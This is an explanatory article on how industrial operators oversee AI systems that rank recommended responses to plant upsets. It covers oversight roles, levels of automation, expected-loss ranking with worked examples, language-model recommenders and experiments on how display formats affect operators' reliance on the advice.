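# Human oversight of AI recommendations in high-stakes industrial work

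## What an oversight arrangement for AI recommendations consists of

In chemical plants, refineries and electricity networks, a few operators watch the process on screens in a control room and adjust it. Some control rooms now have software that, when something goes wrong, works out several possible responses and ranks them by how well each should perform. The operator can follow, change or reject any of these ranked recommendations. The software counts as a decision-support system as long as a person makes the choice and carries it out.

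The software can be wrong, so somebody has to check it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor the system and step in when their professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature on a form is not enough by itself. An oversight arrangement consists of the people a company assigns to this purpose and the screens, rules and records they work with.

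The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the classes of system subject to its main duties. Those duties do not yet apply.

### The control room

An operator watches temperatures, pressures, flows, tank levels and valve positions, mostly as numbers and trend lines. For most of a shift, the operator supervises automatic controllers, each of which keeps one measurement near its target. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) observes that a process plant may automate normal running and shutdown but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. Operators in such a plant therefore take over when the process is hardest to predict.

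Operators usually step in when an alarm goes off. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm as a sound, a flashing indication and a message, generally set off when a measurement passes a chosen limit on its way to an undesirable or unsafe value. Unlike a notification, an alarm marks a problem that needs action. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that every alarm should have a defined response, and that the limit should leave the operator enough time to complete it before the condition escalates. In a sense, then, each alarm already comes with a recommendation, which is the response prepared for that condition. Software that recommends actions is most useful when many alarms arrive together and the prepared responses no longer form a workable plan.

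Engineers call that situation an alarm flood. Under IChemE guidance, a flood starts at around ten alarms in ten minutes and ends once the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At that starting rate, the operator has about a minute to read each alarm, find its cause, choose a response and carry it out.

The refinery accident at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994 is the standard case. A lightning storm disturbed several units that morning, and operators faced a barrage of alarms for the next five hours. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no working outlet. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas to be burned. A pipe there failed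 and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. The failures HSE lists include too many alarms, control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

Better advice might have helped with the last of these. But the valve signal was false, and software that ranked actions using that signal would have relied on the same error. An overseer in that position needs a way to check the valve's actual state.

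Plants also have protections that act regardless of what the operator decides or the software recommends. A safety instrumented system has sensors and logic that trip equipment or close valves when a measurement crosses a hard limit, without anyone's approval. Relief valves open under pressure alone. These protections have limits, though. At Milford Haven, the designers of the flare system had not planned for so much liquid.

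Automatic protections can also depend on the operator. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers safety functions in which a sensor raises an alarm and a person has to respond. If a plant relies on such a function to cut the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten, HSE classes it as a safety instrumented system, and the relevant standard allows the operator to be part of that system. An AI recommendation shown beside one of these alarms can change a human response that is already included in the plant's safety calculations.

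### One recommendation, step by step

For *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) built a working example of an oversight arrangement in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. It shows most of the steps a recommendation passes through.

The chain begins with measurements from the process. The formaldehyde system feeds them into a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities repeated over successive time steps. Experts build the diagram from their knowledge of the plant, including the physical equations for its components. The system uses it to infer whether a fault has occurred and which one. No person acts at this point, but the result depends on the instruments the plant company chose and maintains, and on the developer's decision about which faults the diagram can represent.

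The diagram then scores each available action by combining how good each outcome would be with how probable it is, and selects the action with the highest score. A separate reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error how to bring the process back to its target, works out the specific setting. The operator thus receives a procedure and a value to enter.

The display shows this to the operator and updates the procedure as the state of the plant changes. Participants in the experiment could also consult ordinary on-screen procedures, and Abbas and colleagues compared those who relied on the AI support, the on-screen procedures, or both. An operator who has both sources can notice when they conflict.

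The operator then decides whether to follow the recommendation or reject it. The operator can also make a correction, which alters or replaces the recommended action or undoes one already carried out. Execution is a separate step, in which the operator enters the new setting or asks a colleague outside to turn a valve by hand, and the controllers and the process respond.

The last two steps are recording and review, which a plant needs more than an experiment does. The system has to record what it recommended, what the operator saw and what the operator did, because nobody can tell from a log of valve movements alone whether an operator departed from the advice. Somebody then has to review those records. If a process engineer finds that every shift rejects the same recommendation, the engineer can ask for a change to the software or to how the shifts work.

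These steps involve four roles. The provider builds the AI system or has it built, then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, here the plant or network company, uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds a recommender for its own control room can be both provider and deployer. The operator works for the deployer and acts on the recommendation or against it. The designated person is the individual the deployer names to oversee the AI system, and may also be the operator. Gaube and colleagues insist on naming this person because oversight does not arise incidentally, and the people who carry it out need an explicit assignment, training and a place in the organisation.

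They also separate two layers that people in a control room can easily confuse. The task layer contains the job, the AI system and the people who use it. The oversight layer contains the people who watch over all of that. In their hospital example, the radiologists who review the software's findings on a brain scan belong to the task layer, while a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a safety officer who monitors the software for declining performance belong to the oversight layer. By the same distinction, an operator who works through a ranked list is first of all a user. Whether that person is also an overseer depends on what else the deployer has arranged.

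### Levels of automation

Installations differ in how much the software does by itself. The usual measure is a ten-level scale for the choice of an action, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The right-hand column below is an addition to their scale.

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
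|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action follows |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action follows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action follows |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action follows |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | No action follows |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7–10 | Acts by itself and informs the operator always (7), on request (8), when its own rules call for it (9) or never (10) | The action has already gone ahead |

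A short ranked list is at level 3. It moves closer to level 4 if the display highlights the top item, since an operator in a hurry may read no further. Adding an "accept" button that sends the new setting straight to the controllers makes it level 5, because the system then carries out the action the operator has approved. The scale covers only the choice of action. Gathering information, analysing it and carrying out the action are separate functions in the 2000 model, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. The formaldehyde system is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, but the operator carries out the action.

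An installation can move between levels. Abbas and colleagues foresee a version that would ask for approval to automate the recovery, which is level 5. They also propose that automated intervention should start when the system detects a rising workload or predicts that the operator will probably fail. Help may well be most useful then, but the operator also has the least attention to spare to notice that the division of labour has changed.

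### Gate and switch

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6 of the scale differs in kind from the others. Up to level 5, the human contribution is constitutive, meaning that the process produces no decision without it. From level 6 on, the process reaches its result by default, and the human role can only be corrective, meaning that a person may be able to prevent, modify or override that result. They call the constitutive role a gate and the corrective role a switch, and use them to define the loose terms "human in the loop" (gate) and "human on the loop" (switch). A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine.

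Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on which process is in question, so anyone applying it to a plant has to specify the process. The system can produce the ranked list without the operator, but changing the plant on the basis of that list requires the operator's approval. A complication peculiar to industrial work is that the reaction in the vessel continues while the software waits for approval. Requiring approval therefore protects people only for as long as waiting is safe, which may be a matter of minutes in an upset.

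Baum and Laux hold that a switch, which lets a person stop the software, can give at least as much control as a gate, which blocks every action until a person approves it. They count a person as an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared, and in a position to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, so that the risks the AI brings fall substantially. An operator at a gate who approves every recommendation within two seconds may meet none of these conditions, since the plant receives the same actions it would have received without the operator, slightly later. A supervisor who approves nothing, but who knows the process and can stop the software, may meet all of them.

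Their argument is definitional and includes no measurement of how often operators behave like this. How much it matters in practice depends on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking. Approval gates will catch a good share of the bad advice if this bias is weak among trained operators, but little if it is strong.

To check a recommendation, an operator also needs an independent basis for judging it. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached the same judgement by independent means from people whose judgement depends on the system's own picture of the situation. An operator who reads the raw trends before looking at the ranked list belongs to the first group. One who knows the upset only through the software's summary is closer to the second, and can reject a recommendation without any separate grounds for doing so. Baum and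 Laux treat the distinction as a matter of degree, and long use can move a person from the first group toward the second. In their example, a clinician who has worked with a warning system for years comes to see danger in the system's terms, even when overriding it.

This makes the operator an awkward choice as designated person. An operator who must act for the process to continue is part of that process, and has to step back from their own work to judge it. Baum and Laux accept that there is sometimes nobody else, as on a night shift with one person at the console. They suggest making disagreement visible, for instance by comparing the operator's judgement with an independent benchmark, or spreading oversight over several levels. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. Real-time oversight halts or overrides single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight reviews results over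 days or weeks and leads to retraining, redesign or a change in working practice. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

In a plant, the operator or a shift supervisor would provide the real-time level and a process engineer the systemic one. The engineer can also set limits in advance on what the software may recommend, and revise them as the records come in. Baum and Laux class this as corrective control too, though it cannot correct a particular decision during an upset. Only someone who is present, understands the upset and has the authority to depart from the list can do that. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that leave such a person responsible but without the means to prevent harm.

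## How the recommended actions are ranked

An operator who wants to depart from a ranked list needs some idea of why the software put one action above another. The usual basis is expected loss. Given the measurements, the software assigns a probability to each possible cause of the upset. It also holds a figure for what each action would cost under each cause. It multiplies every cost by the probability of the cause and adds up the results:

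L(a) = sum over causes of P(cause | data) × loss(a, cause)

The action with the smallest L(a) goes first. Some designers put the action with the highest expected utility first instead, which gives the same order if the utility is the loss with its sign reversed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), a machine learning paper, credits the rule to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage. It adds that the losses can be hard to specify in practice.

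### An invented upset

The following plant upset and its numbers are invented. The flow reading on a line that feeds a reactor drops sharply and sets off an alarm. The control valve may have failed (probability 0.6), the flow sensor may be faulty (0.3), or the line may be leaking (0.1). The operator can switch to a backup valve, shut the unit down, or have a colleague inspect the sensor before doing anything else. Losses are in thousands of euros.

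| Action | Valve failure (0.6) | Sensor fault (0.3) | Leak (0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the backup valve | 10 | 20 | 400 | 52 |
| Shut down | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Inspect the sensor first | 60 | 5 | 600 | 97.5 |

For the backup valve, the sum is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 400 = 52. The leak contributes 40 of the 52, although it is the least likely cause, because switching to the backup valve would send more liquid into a leaking line. A shutdown costs 80 in lost production whatever the cause. Inspection does little harm if the sensor is at fault, but a failed valve or a leak does more damage while the colleague walks out to look. The software therefore ranks switching to the backup valve first, shutting down second and inspecting third.

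The table lists inspection as an action alongside the other two, although inspecting does not itself change the process. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) treats gathering information the same way, as an option that adds its own loss to the final loss. The three figures for inspection must therefore also include the effects of what the operator does afterwards, so whoever fills in the table has to make assumptions about how long the walk takes and what happens next.

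A different rule can reverse the order even with the same figures in the table. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* mentions minimax, which minimises the worst case. The worst outcomes here are 400 for switching, 80 for shutting down and 600 for inspecting, so minimax ranks shutting down first. A cautious plant manager could prefer that rule.

### The formaldehyde-plant system

The formaldehyde-plant system that Abbas and colleagues tested performs this kind of calculation on a simulated process. *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) presents its algorithm. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model was built and works through three faults.

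The software first looks for a fault by a method called conflict analysis. Each reading e has some probability on its own, and the readings together have a joint probability. The software computes

conf = log [ P(e1) × P(e2) × … × P(en) / P(e1, e2, …, en) ]

A positive value means the readings are less probable together than if they were independent. A fault counts as the explanation if adding it to the evidence brings the value below zero. In the first worked case, automatic control of the nitrogen flow into a tank is on, which normally keeps the flow at 3.9 to 4 cubic metres per hour, but the measured flow is far lower. Adding "control valve failure" to the evidence removes the conflict.

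In the procedure Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe, the software then assumes the identified fault is correct and compares actions on that basis. This is narrower than the formula above, which accounts for every possible cause. In the invented upset, the same shortcut would mean assuming valve failure and comparing losses of 10, 80 and 60. Switching would still rank first, but inspection would move up to second and the leak would no longer count. In the second worked case, the software cannot at first distinguish a failure of the automatic control from a failure of the main nitrogen supply, and it wrongly selects the control failure. It changes the diagnosis when the conflict remains at a re-evaluation ten seconds later. That correction depends on the wrong diagnosis leaving a visible contradiction in the readings.

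With the fault fixed, the remaining uncertainty is about what the plant will do next, and the probabilities for this come largely from physics. For instance, the pressure in the tank can be calculated from the mass of gas and the volume it fills. Because the diagram uses ranges instead of exact values, the team drew 25 values from each range of mass and volume, calculated the resulting pressures, and worked out how probable each pressure range was. The diagram links these probability tables over ten one-minute steps to forecast the next ten minutes.

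Each accident has a monetary loss. A tank explosion costs about USD 1 million, a figure from a handbook on loss prevention. The probability of an explosion is zero while the tank pressure stays between 101,200 and 102,600 pascals, close to atmospheric pressure. Each possible setting changes the forecast pressure, which changes the probability of an accident and so the expected cost.

For the first fault, the best-scoring action is to turn off automatic control and set the nitrogen flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. That range is of little use to an operator who has to enter one number, so the reinforcement learning agent narrows it to 5.6. The agent's training rewarded only closeness to the targets and did not include accident costs. Mietkiewicz and colleagues designed the software to show only the diagram's range if the agent's value falls outside it.

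The published algorithm gives the operator one recommendation rather than a list. When several anomalies occur together, the software picks the procedure with the highest expected utility. When there is only one, it uses the procedure that the designers linked to that anomaly in advance. The diagram can score every option, so a display could show the runners-up, but this system does not.

Ranking actions this way takes a lot of modelling. Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged that modelling the whole process was infeasible within their project, and built a separate, smaller model for the third fault. Narrower ranges would make the forecasts more precise, but the probability tables would soon become too large to compute in time.

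### Rankings from language models

Language models, which generate text and can read alarms and procedures as well as numbers, avoid much of that work. In software operations they already produce ranked lists, though usually of causes rather than actions. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis, describes the typical output as a ranked list of candidate causes with supporting evidence. The system in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), built for autonomous heavy vehicles, runs several language-model analysts in parallel on each incident, including one that reconstructs the timeline and another that examines alternative explanations.

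*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a system that recommends actions in response to faults in a simulated acetone plant. A language model can rank the possible faults from a fixed catalogue and give the evidence for and against each. A planner then uses the three highest-ranked faults to look up the relevant equipment and permitted actions. A second language-model step writes a plan of up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump and lowering a target. The commands form one plan and are not ranked alternatives. The second step doesn't use a table of losses, so nobody can recalculate why this plan was chosen over another.

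Vyas and Mercangöz therefore focus on checking the plan before it reaches the plant. With no agent, 18 of their 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. Three of the four language models they tried reduced this to between five and eight when some form of check screened their proposals. The fourth and smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, led to 13 stops with no check. Fixed rules on which actions were admissible lowered this to 7, but using a language model as the checker raised it to 15. The simulated process was paused during each decision, so these figures do not include the effects of slow advice.

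Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, give the language model a smaller job. A network company has switched off some lines to avoid starting wildfires, and the operator must decide which others to open. The model proposes several switching plans, and ordinary power-flow calculations then score them. When both cost and voltage matter, the score is

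Score = cost + λ × voltage penalty

where λ sets how heavily voltage problems weigh. The plan with the lowest score wins. This brings back a ranking that an engineer can recompute, although only among the plans the model happened to propose. Those were often poor before extra training, when the power-flow calculation failed in half of the scenarios. Training on examples from an optimiser cut the failures to single digits.

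Other designers write the order of preference into the model's instructions. *Grid-Agent* (2025) does this for power networks with a prioritised list of action types. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) instead ranks aims, with process safety first, followed by equipment, continued operation, product quality and economics. Under a strict order of this kind, no saving can make up for a loss of safety, as it can when actions are ranked by expected loss. A model that followed Alhazmi's order strictly would probably put shutdown first in the invented upset, because there is some chance of the leak.

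Alhazmi's trials on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, also show that a diagnosis and an action can succeed or fail separately. The main model's first diagnosis was right in 10 of 39 episodes and its final one in 26, yet the plant kept running in all 39. In a separate test of fixed responses, turning on a set of protective control loops worked for every type of disturbance. A 25% cut in production worked in every feed-loss scenario but in only 9% of those where the feed composition had changed. A wrong diagnosis does little harm if the action it leads to also suits the real cause. But across four configurations, the models intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes where they should have left the plant alone.

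When a language model ranks actions directly, it has to combine probabilities and losses itself. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this with the simplest possible choice, to act or to hold. The expected-loss rule then reduces to a threshold: act if the probability of the event is at least

p* = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

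If the two costs are 100 and 1,000, the threshold is about 0.09. When six small models stated a probability and then chose directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted that probability. Working through the calculation in steps reduced the error to between 5% and 8% for three of the six, and extra training also helped. Without extra training, the models rarely detected that one of the costs was missing. Small models matter for plants because a company that keeps its data on site may be unable to use larger ones.

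*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that larger models did better. The strongest model whose thresholds it plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the thresholds its instructions implied. Weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording, and were often higher when the same choice was presented as a bet. None of the paper's cases was industrial, but a control-room system would easily catch this fault by describing the same upset in different words and checking whether the ranking of actions stayed the same.

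The losses behind a direct ranking are harder to determine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred the losses that would best explain models' choices in medical cases. All the models, including GPT-5, struggled to describe those losses accurately or to adopt different ones when instructed. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that newer models may be easier to instruct. Still, an operator who asks a model why it ranked one action first could receive reasons that do not match the losses behind its choice.

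Some designers avoid the difficulty by not letting the language model choose the action. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), an optimiser produces the action and the language model explains it to the operator. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (2026) uses the language model only to extract relationships from plant documents, and a separate numerical policy makes the decisions.

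### What the order leaves out

Even a correctly calculated ranking leaves out most of the calculation. Suppose the probability of a leak in the invented upset were 0.17 instead of 0.1, with the sensor fault still at 0.3. The expected losses would be 79,300 euros for switching, 80,000 for shutting down and 135,300 for inspecting. The operator would see the same ranking, although the gap between the first two actions would have fallen from 28,000 euros to 700.

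The advice changes a little beyond that point. If q is the probability of a leak, the probability of valve failure is 0.7 − q, and switching has an expected loss of 10 × (0.7 − q) + 6 + 400 × q, or 13 + 390q. This passes 80 when q is about 0.17, and shutdown becomes the best action. Leaks are rare, so a plant's own records may not be enough to tell a probability of 0.10 from one of 0.18. The split between the other two causes matters much less, because moving 0.1 of probability from valve failure to sensor fault raises the expected loss of switching by only 1.

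The operator should therefore focus on whether the line is leaking, but would have no reason to suspect a leak from a list with "switch to the backup valve" at the top. If the operator could find out immediately and reliably, they could shut down if there is a leak and switch to the backup valve if there isn't, which would reduce the expected loss from 52 to 20. A quick look at a gas detector might be enough to find out, but the software cannot recommend this check unless somebody has entered it as an action.

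In four *OperAItor* scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they evaluated would have saved the run. Software that ranks a fixed set of actions would still put one of them first. An operator needs to see each action's expected loss, or a comparison with doing nothing, to know when the top-ranked action is a bad one.

The list of causes may also be incomplete. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), which deals with software failures, points out that a language model cannot find a cause that earlier processing has left out of its candidates. The fixed catalogues in *OperAItor* and in Alhazmi's system prevent the model from making up a fault, but they have this same limitation. If the software also assigns probabilities, these add up to one across the listed causes even when the true cause is something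 else. Suppose the invented upset had a fourth possible cause, a blockage with probability 0.1, and the other three shared the remaining 0.9 in their old proportions. Shutdown should then rank first if switching during a blockage would cost more than 332,000 euros. Software without the blockage in its model would still rank switching first, with an expected cost of 52,000 euros against 80,000 for shutdown.

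The information the software collects and passes to the model has a similar effect. At first, Alhazmi gave the model the target and measured values for product composition, but not the difference between them. In one scenario, the model took no action while the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary included the difference, the model corrected the composition in every run.

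The losses also depend on what someone chose to count. In the formaldehyde system they are the financial costs of accidents. If a company enters only its own repairs and lost production, injuries to workers or neighbours are not counted. In the invented upset, raising the cost of switching during a leak from 400 to anything above 680 puts shutdown first, and one serious injury could easily account for the difference. Chehade and Zhu assign the same cost to every megawatt of unmet demand, so a hospital counts the same as a warehouse. They leave λ to "operational priorities", so in practice someone at the network company decides how much extra cost a steadier voltage is worth. An operator may reject the first recommendation because they disagree with one of these values, even if they accept every probability behind it.

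## How the ranked list is shown to the operator

The software ranks the three actions in the hypothetical upset using nine losses, three probabilities and three totals. The display can show the operator all fifteen numbers, or only the words "switch to the backup valve".

Experiments on what to show users have mostly used students, paid online participants or doctors. Doctors resemble control-room operators in their training and responsibility, but the case they are judging usually doesn't change while they think. The formaldehyde-plant trial used a simulated control room, but it compared people with and without AI support rather than different layouts.

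### One answer or several

The suggestion box in the formaldehyde-plant simulator shows one procedure at a time. GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI tools deployed in a network control room. A recent experiment with doctors gives some reason to doubt that showing several options is safer, even though it lets the operator compare them.

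*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists, randomly divided into four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans, with no time limit. One group worked without AI. The others had help from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats. The ranked list gave the five most likely diagnoses in descending order, each with a short justification.

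| What GPT-4 showed | Its first answer was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists followed a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. In the hypothetical upset, this would do the most harm if the true cause were the blockage that nobody had entered.

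The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some wrong diagnoses are easier to believe than others. When the team kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with a single diagnosis. The list may therefore do little harm when its first item is as good as the single answer would have been. Still, radiologists often followed a wrong first item, so we can't assume that people use the alternatives just because they can see them.

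The wording of advice also affects decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares advice worded as a recommended treatment, as options to consider and as options to avoid. Warnings changed decisions least overall. But when a warning wrongly listed a good plan as one to avoid, the share of participants choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A control-room display that greys out shutdown as "not advised" could similarly deter operators from choosing it during a leak, when shutdown is the best action.

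### Order and position

People tend to prefer certain positions in a list even when the order means nothing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click studies of search results, and also compares people with language models. People's choices depended on position even when the items were in random order, and more so than most models' choices did.

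This bias is hard to see in a ranked list because the best item is supposed to be at the top. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, includes a study of 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians could see an AI system's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of consultations and the top one in 60.9%, so when they chose from the list, they took the first item 72% of the time. That figure could result from an accurate ranking or from clinicians seldom reading past the first item.

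A plant company can use its training simulator to test whether crews weigh the recommended actions or choose by position on the list. It can give all crews the same upset but swap the top two actions for some of them. If crews pick whichever action is listed first, they are not weighing the actions. Shuffling the list on the live system would be a bad idea, because operators under pressure should not have to hunt for an item.

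The display can at least avoid ranking options that are nearly equal. At a leak probability of 0.17, switching and shutting down are only 700 euros apart, and no plant knows its probabilities that precisely, so the two belong side by side, unnumbered. A ranking is easier to defend at the original probability, where the gap is far wider.

### Scores and margins

Many displays add a confidence rating to the advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested this with 131 students who had 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. An automated adviser recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate.

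The labels improved neither accuracy nor speed overall. When confidence was high, students accepted right advice more often (91% of missions, against 87% when it was lower) but rejected wrong advice less often (64% against 74%). The labels changed how much students trusted the adviser but didn't help them recognize when it was wrong.

A margin could be more useful because it can show what would change the recommendation. For the invented upset, the screen might read, "Switching 52, shutting down 80. Shutting down becomes better if a leak is more likely than about 17%." The operator could then check whether a leak is that likely. This is a design argument that the vehicle experiment did not test.

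### Sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing how many answers to show. It produces a longer list when the prediction is uncertain and a shorter one when it is not, and it guarantees how often the list will contain the right answer.

In the common version, split conformal prediction, an engineer collects n past upsets whose true causes are known and which the software did not learn from. Each past upset gets a score:

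score = 1 − (probability the software gave to the true cause)

A high score means that the true cause came as a surprise. To guarantee a success rate of 1 − α, the engineer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

as the cut-off q. In a new upset, the list includes every cause with a probability of at least 1 − q. Then

P(the list contains the true cause) ≥ 1 − α

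If the new upset is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted order, so the chance that it falls at or below position k is at least k/(n + 1). The guarantee holds even if the software's probabilities are wrong, although poor probabilities make the lists longer.

Suppose the plant has 99 past upsets and wants a 90% guarantee, so k is 90, and the 90th score is 0.75. The list then includes every cause with a probability of at least 0.25. In the invented upset, those are valve failure (0.6) and sensor fault (0.3). The leak, at 0.1, is left off, although it accounts for 40 of the 52 in the expected loss of switching. The guarantee is an average over all upsets, so if leaks cause fewer than one upset in ten, the software could miss every leak and still meet it. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a leak, and an operator who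 assumed it did would risk a large loss.

The method also needs past cases with known right answers. Maintenance records usually show the cause, but seldom which action would have been best, because only one action was tried. A guaranteed set of causes is therefore more realistic than a guaranteed set of actions, unless a simulator can supply the missing outcomes. The guarantee does not cover kinds of upset the plant has never had.

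The evidence from ordinary tasks is encouraging. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with 450 paid participants on three tasks, including recognising objects in pictures and emotions in text. Some participants had no help, some saw a list of fixed length and some saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, yet people were more accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were also fastest with conformal sets on two tasks, but on the emotion task people without help were fastest, since a list takes time to read.

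None of those tasks had one answer that was far worse to miss than the others. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* raises the related objection that nobody has properly defined how a person should use a set. The operator needs to know how probable each cause is in order to compare losses, but a cause's presence on the list does not show this.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) distinguishes systems that confine people to the set of options shown from lenient ones that let them override it. Confining people to the set can raise average accuracy by preventing some human errors. But in a plant, a set with a 90% guarantee of containing the right answer could omit it in up to one upset in ten, so only a lenient system is acceptable.

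### Reasons, and evidence for and against

Explanations seem to help mainly when the advice is right, even though they are the usual remedy for blind acceptance. In half of the vehicle missions, Tatasciore and colleagues also showed how the adviser had calculated its answer, so an attentive student could spot a factor it had missed. Students then accepted right advice more often (about 91% of the time, up from 86%) and decided about a second faster, but their rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used this task and found the same pattern. Similarly, the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only the answer.

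That is a problem for oversight, which is meant to catch wrong advice. Part of the problem may be the effort of checking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. During an alarm flood, checking a paragraph of reasoning about the reactor feed probably takes at least as much effort as doing the task alone, while checking a single gas detector reading might take less.

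Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Under his "evaluative AI", the software need not recommend anything. It filters out unlikely options, and the person picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version around a measure called the weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence e and a hypothesis h, its usual form is

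weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

A positive weight of evidence supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the invented upset, suppose a gas detector on the line sounds in 80% of leaks and 2% of other upsets. If the detector is silent, the weight of evidence for a leak is log(0.20 / 0.98), or about −1.6. The probability of a leak falls from 10% to about 2%, and the expected loss of switching falls from 52 to 22. If the detector sounds, the weight is log(0.80 / 0.02), or about +3.7. The probability of a leak then rises to 82%, the expected loss of switching rises to 329, and shutting down becomes the best action.

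Experiments have had mixed results on whether this format improves people's decisions. Le and colleagues found that people were more accurate and relied less on the AI with this format than with recommendations or with explanations alone, though they also rejected correct advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement. In that experiment, people saw the evidence only if they asked for it, and they made little use of it.

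Leaving out the recommendation can also make choices slower and less accurate. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students up to 60 seconds per vehicle mission, with a recommendation in half of the missions. With a recommendation, students were right 89% of the time and took 16.1 seconds, compared with 85% and 17.4 seconds without one. Supporting information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. Without a recommendation, they were slightly better at noticing errors in that information (94% versus 93%).

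One compromise is to show the reasons only when the operator clicks a button. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 with two groups of students, who opened the details in about 41% of missions but chose no more accurately as a result. Almost a quarter of the second group never opened them. Students opened the details more often for missions they found difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more money. If operators behave similarly, a "Why?" link is a poor place for the evidence about a leak, because mistakes about leaks are costly even when the decision looks easy.

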